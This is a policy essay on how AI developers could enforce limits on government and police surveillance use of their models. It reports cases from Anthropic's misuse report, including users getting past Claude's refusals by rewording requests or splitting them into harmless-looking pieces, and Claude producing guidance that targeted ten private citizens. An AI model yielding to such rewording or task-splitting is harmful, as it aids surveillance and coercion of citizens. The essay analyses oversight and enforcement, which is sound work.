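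Anthropic couldn't do even this on the Pentagon's classified networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on use there were purely contractual, so the company would have learned of a breach only if someone reported it. This lack of access helped Anthropic answer the sabotage claim in court. A developer that builds in the means to enforce an authorisation condition gives up part of that defence.

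Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in a missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). The strike, on 28 February, killed at least 120 children, and Amnesty International and other investigators concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. US Central Command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them.

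Amodei also said that this use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web found this hard to reconcile with his not knowing how the military had used the model. He may have meant that Maven is designed to leave the decision to a person, which he could know without knowing anything about Minab. But the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Anthropic couldn't tell how carefully anyone had considered each one. An authorisation condition wouldn't cover air strikes, but Anthropic couldn't check even the much simpler rule that a person must decide.

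OpenAI thinks its cloud deployment makes its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. That seems right for some uses. OpenAI could block a request to compile a file on a protester's political views, whereas Anthropic would have had to rely on the model to refuse such a request on the Pentagon's networks.

OpenAI still couldn't tell whether a judge had approved the file unless the department supplied proof. It also couldn't tell where the data came from, because a list of phone locations looks the same whether an agency bought it or got a warrant for it. An employee with a security clearance who saw a breach might be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, let alone to a journalist. Outsiders can't judge what OpenAI may do with what its staff see, because the contract's oversight sections are blacked out.

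### Surveillance that Anthropic found on its own service

The best evidence on enforcement comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes state-linked groups and commercial vendors that used Claude for surveillance in breach of its terms.

In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was a consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and write a dossier on any phone number.

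Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the part of the platform that writes dossiers lost its warrant requirement at the operator's request. Mali's law resembled Force A's, but its intelligence service could search like Force C. A check that the customer can remove offers little protection, so a developer that wants software to require a token should run the check itself or let the court run it.

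An ordinary identity check might have shown Anthropic only that the account holder was a private consultant. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work. But the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own computers, where it runs on other models, so the ban did not stop the platform from running.

A ban disrupts an agency more if it relies on the model every day. One Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Without Claude, it would have to find another model or rehire analysts. The effect of a ban also depends on when it comes. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still being piloted, and Anthropic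 found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

Claude's refusals were unreliable. It refused to write a weekly report for Chinese officials on "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another Chinese case, it complied over many sessions.

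Two Iranian security units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, had 16 Claude accounts. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiles and propaganda, but often helped build software for that work, including a browser extension that harvested social media users' identities. Anthropic's terms excluded both units because of their location, so its country checks had failed before Claude received any requests.

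Another Iranian user asked Claude for malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. An authorisation condition has the same weakness, because a request to profile everyone at a protest is easy to recognise until it is split into tasks such as sorting a table by phone number.

Anthropic says it banned every account it linked to these operations, but it can't count the ones it missed. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that some users moved to open-source models when its safeguards or bans hindered them. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, which supports the view that an agency doesn't need the best model for such work. The bans still left these users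 worse off, since they had chosen Claude over other available models.

Most of these people were hiding from Anthropic and breaking its rules from the start. A police force that buys openly has a reputation and a contract to protect, so a condition would probably work better on it than these cases suggest.

### Resellers, integrators and downloaded models

A developer that reaches the police through an integrator would have to require three things in its contract with the integrator:

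- that the integrator puts the authorisation condition in its own contracts with agencies
- that its product logs every covered search
- that it cuts off a single agency when the developer shows evidence of a breach

Without the last of these, the developer could respond to one dishonest force only by cutting off the integrator and all its other customers. A police force would not believe such a drastic threat.

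The integrator can often enforce the condition better than the developer. Its software detects when an officer has opened the contents of a seized phone, while the developer may see only a request to summarise some messages. The product could require a court-issued token to search for people, and let anyone use translation without one. But the integrator earns its money from the police, and could lose sales to a rival whose product doesn't require a token.

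OpenAI avoids the problem in its cybersecurity programme for governments, which bans reselling access or building the models into other products. Contractors may use the access only for the approved government work. If a developer extended that ban to all police work, it would know its customers far better, but police would lose products such as Axon's report-writing tool.

A cloud reseller can verify who pays for an account and can close it, but the developer sees the requests only if its terms require access to them, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5. Anthropic says it needs 30 days of this data to study attempts to bypass its safeguards. The same records could help to investigate an unapproved search, though a yearly audit would need at least a year of logs.

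Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't read logs of how people use the model or close their accounts. It could train the model to refuse unauthorised uses, but users can retrain a downloaded model to remove the refusal. To enforce the condition on its newest models, a developer has to keep them on servers that it or a trusted partner controls.

### After a breach

Outsiders often discover misuse before the supplier does. Microsoft cut off services to the Israeli unit only after The Guardian reported on it. A developer therefore needs a way for journalists, lawyers and police officers to report suspected breaches, as well as software that looks for them. It also needs a rule about how much evidence justifies suspending service, because a force under investigation will usually say that the evidence is secret.

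A developer can suspend only the searches that need approval, as the model clause does, if it issues separate login credentials for them, much as OpenAI does for its approved cybersecurity users. On a classified network it can't reach, the developer would have to either ask the agency to suspend the searches or refuse to supply the next version.

Even a justified suspension can put the developer in breach of contract, because a standard clause in US federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute. A developer that wants the right to suspend should write it into the contract as an agreed response to unapproved searches, so that using it doesn't count as stopping work.

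Money is a weak remedy against governments. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms make customers cover the cost of claims from misuse, but exempt government bodies that can't legally agree to this. US federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended compensation, because Congress hasn't approved the money. The developer would also struggle to prove its own loss, since the harm falls on the marchers.

The marchers aren't parties to the contract, so in most cases they can't enforce it. Some legal systems, including English law, let a contract give outsiders that right. A developer could use this to let people sue over an unapproved search, but those people would first have to find out about the search, and a police force has little reason to tell them.

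Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic shared details of several surveillance operations with other companies, and it found an unrelated propaganda campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Such warnings make it harder for a banned user to switch to another company's model. Sharing a blacklist of lawful police forces would be riskier, because competitors that jointly refuse a customer may break competition law, and one company's mistake could cut a force off from every leading model.

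The model clause requires the developer to notify the body that oversees the customer. For Force A, this may do more than the suspension, because a judge who learns that officers searched without approval may be able to exclude the evidence or punish the officers. Force B might have an inspector who can discipline officers but can't overrule the chief. Force C may have no oversight body to notify, in which case the developer can still go public or end the contract.
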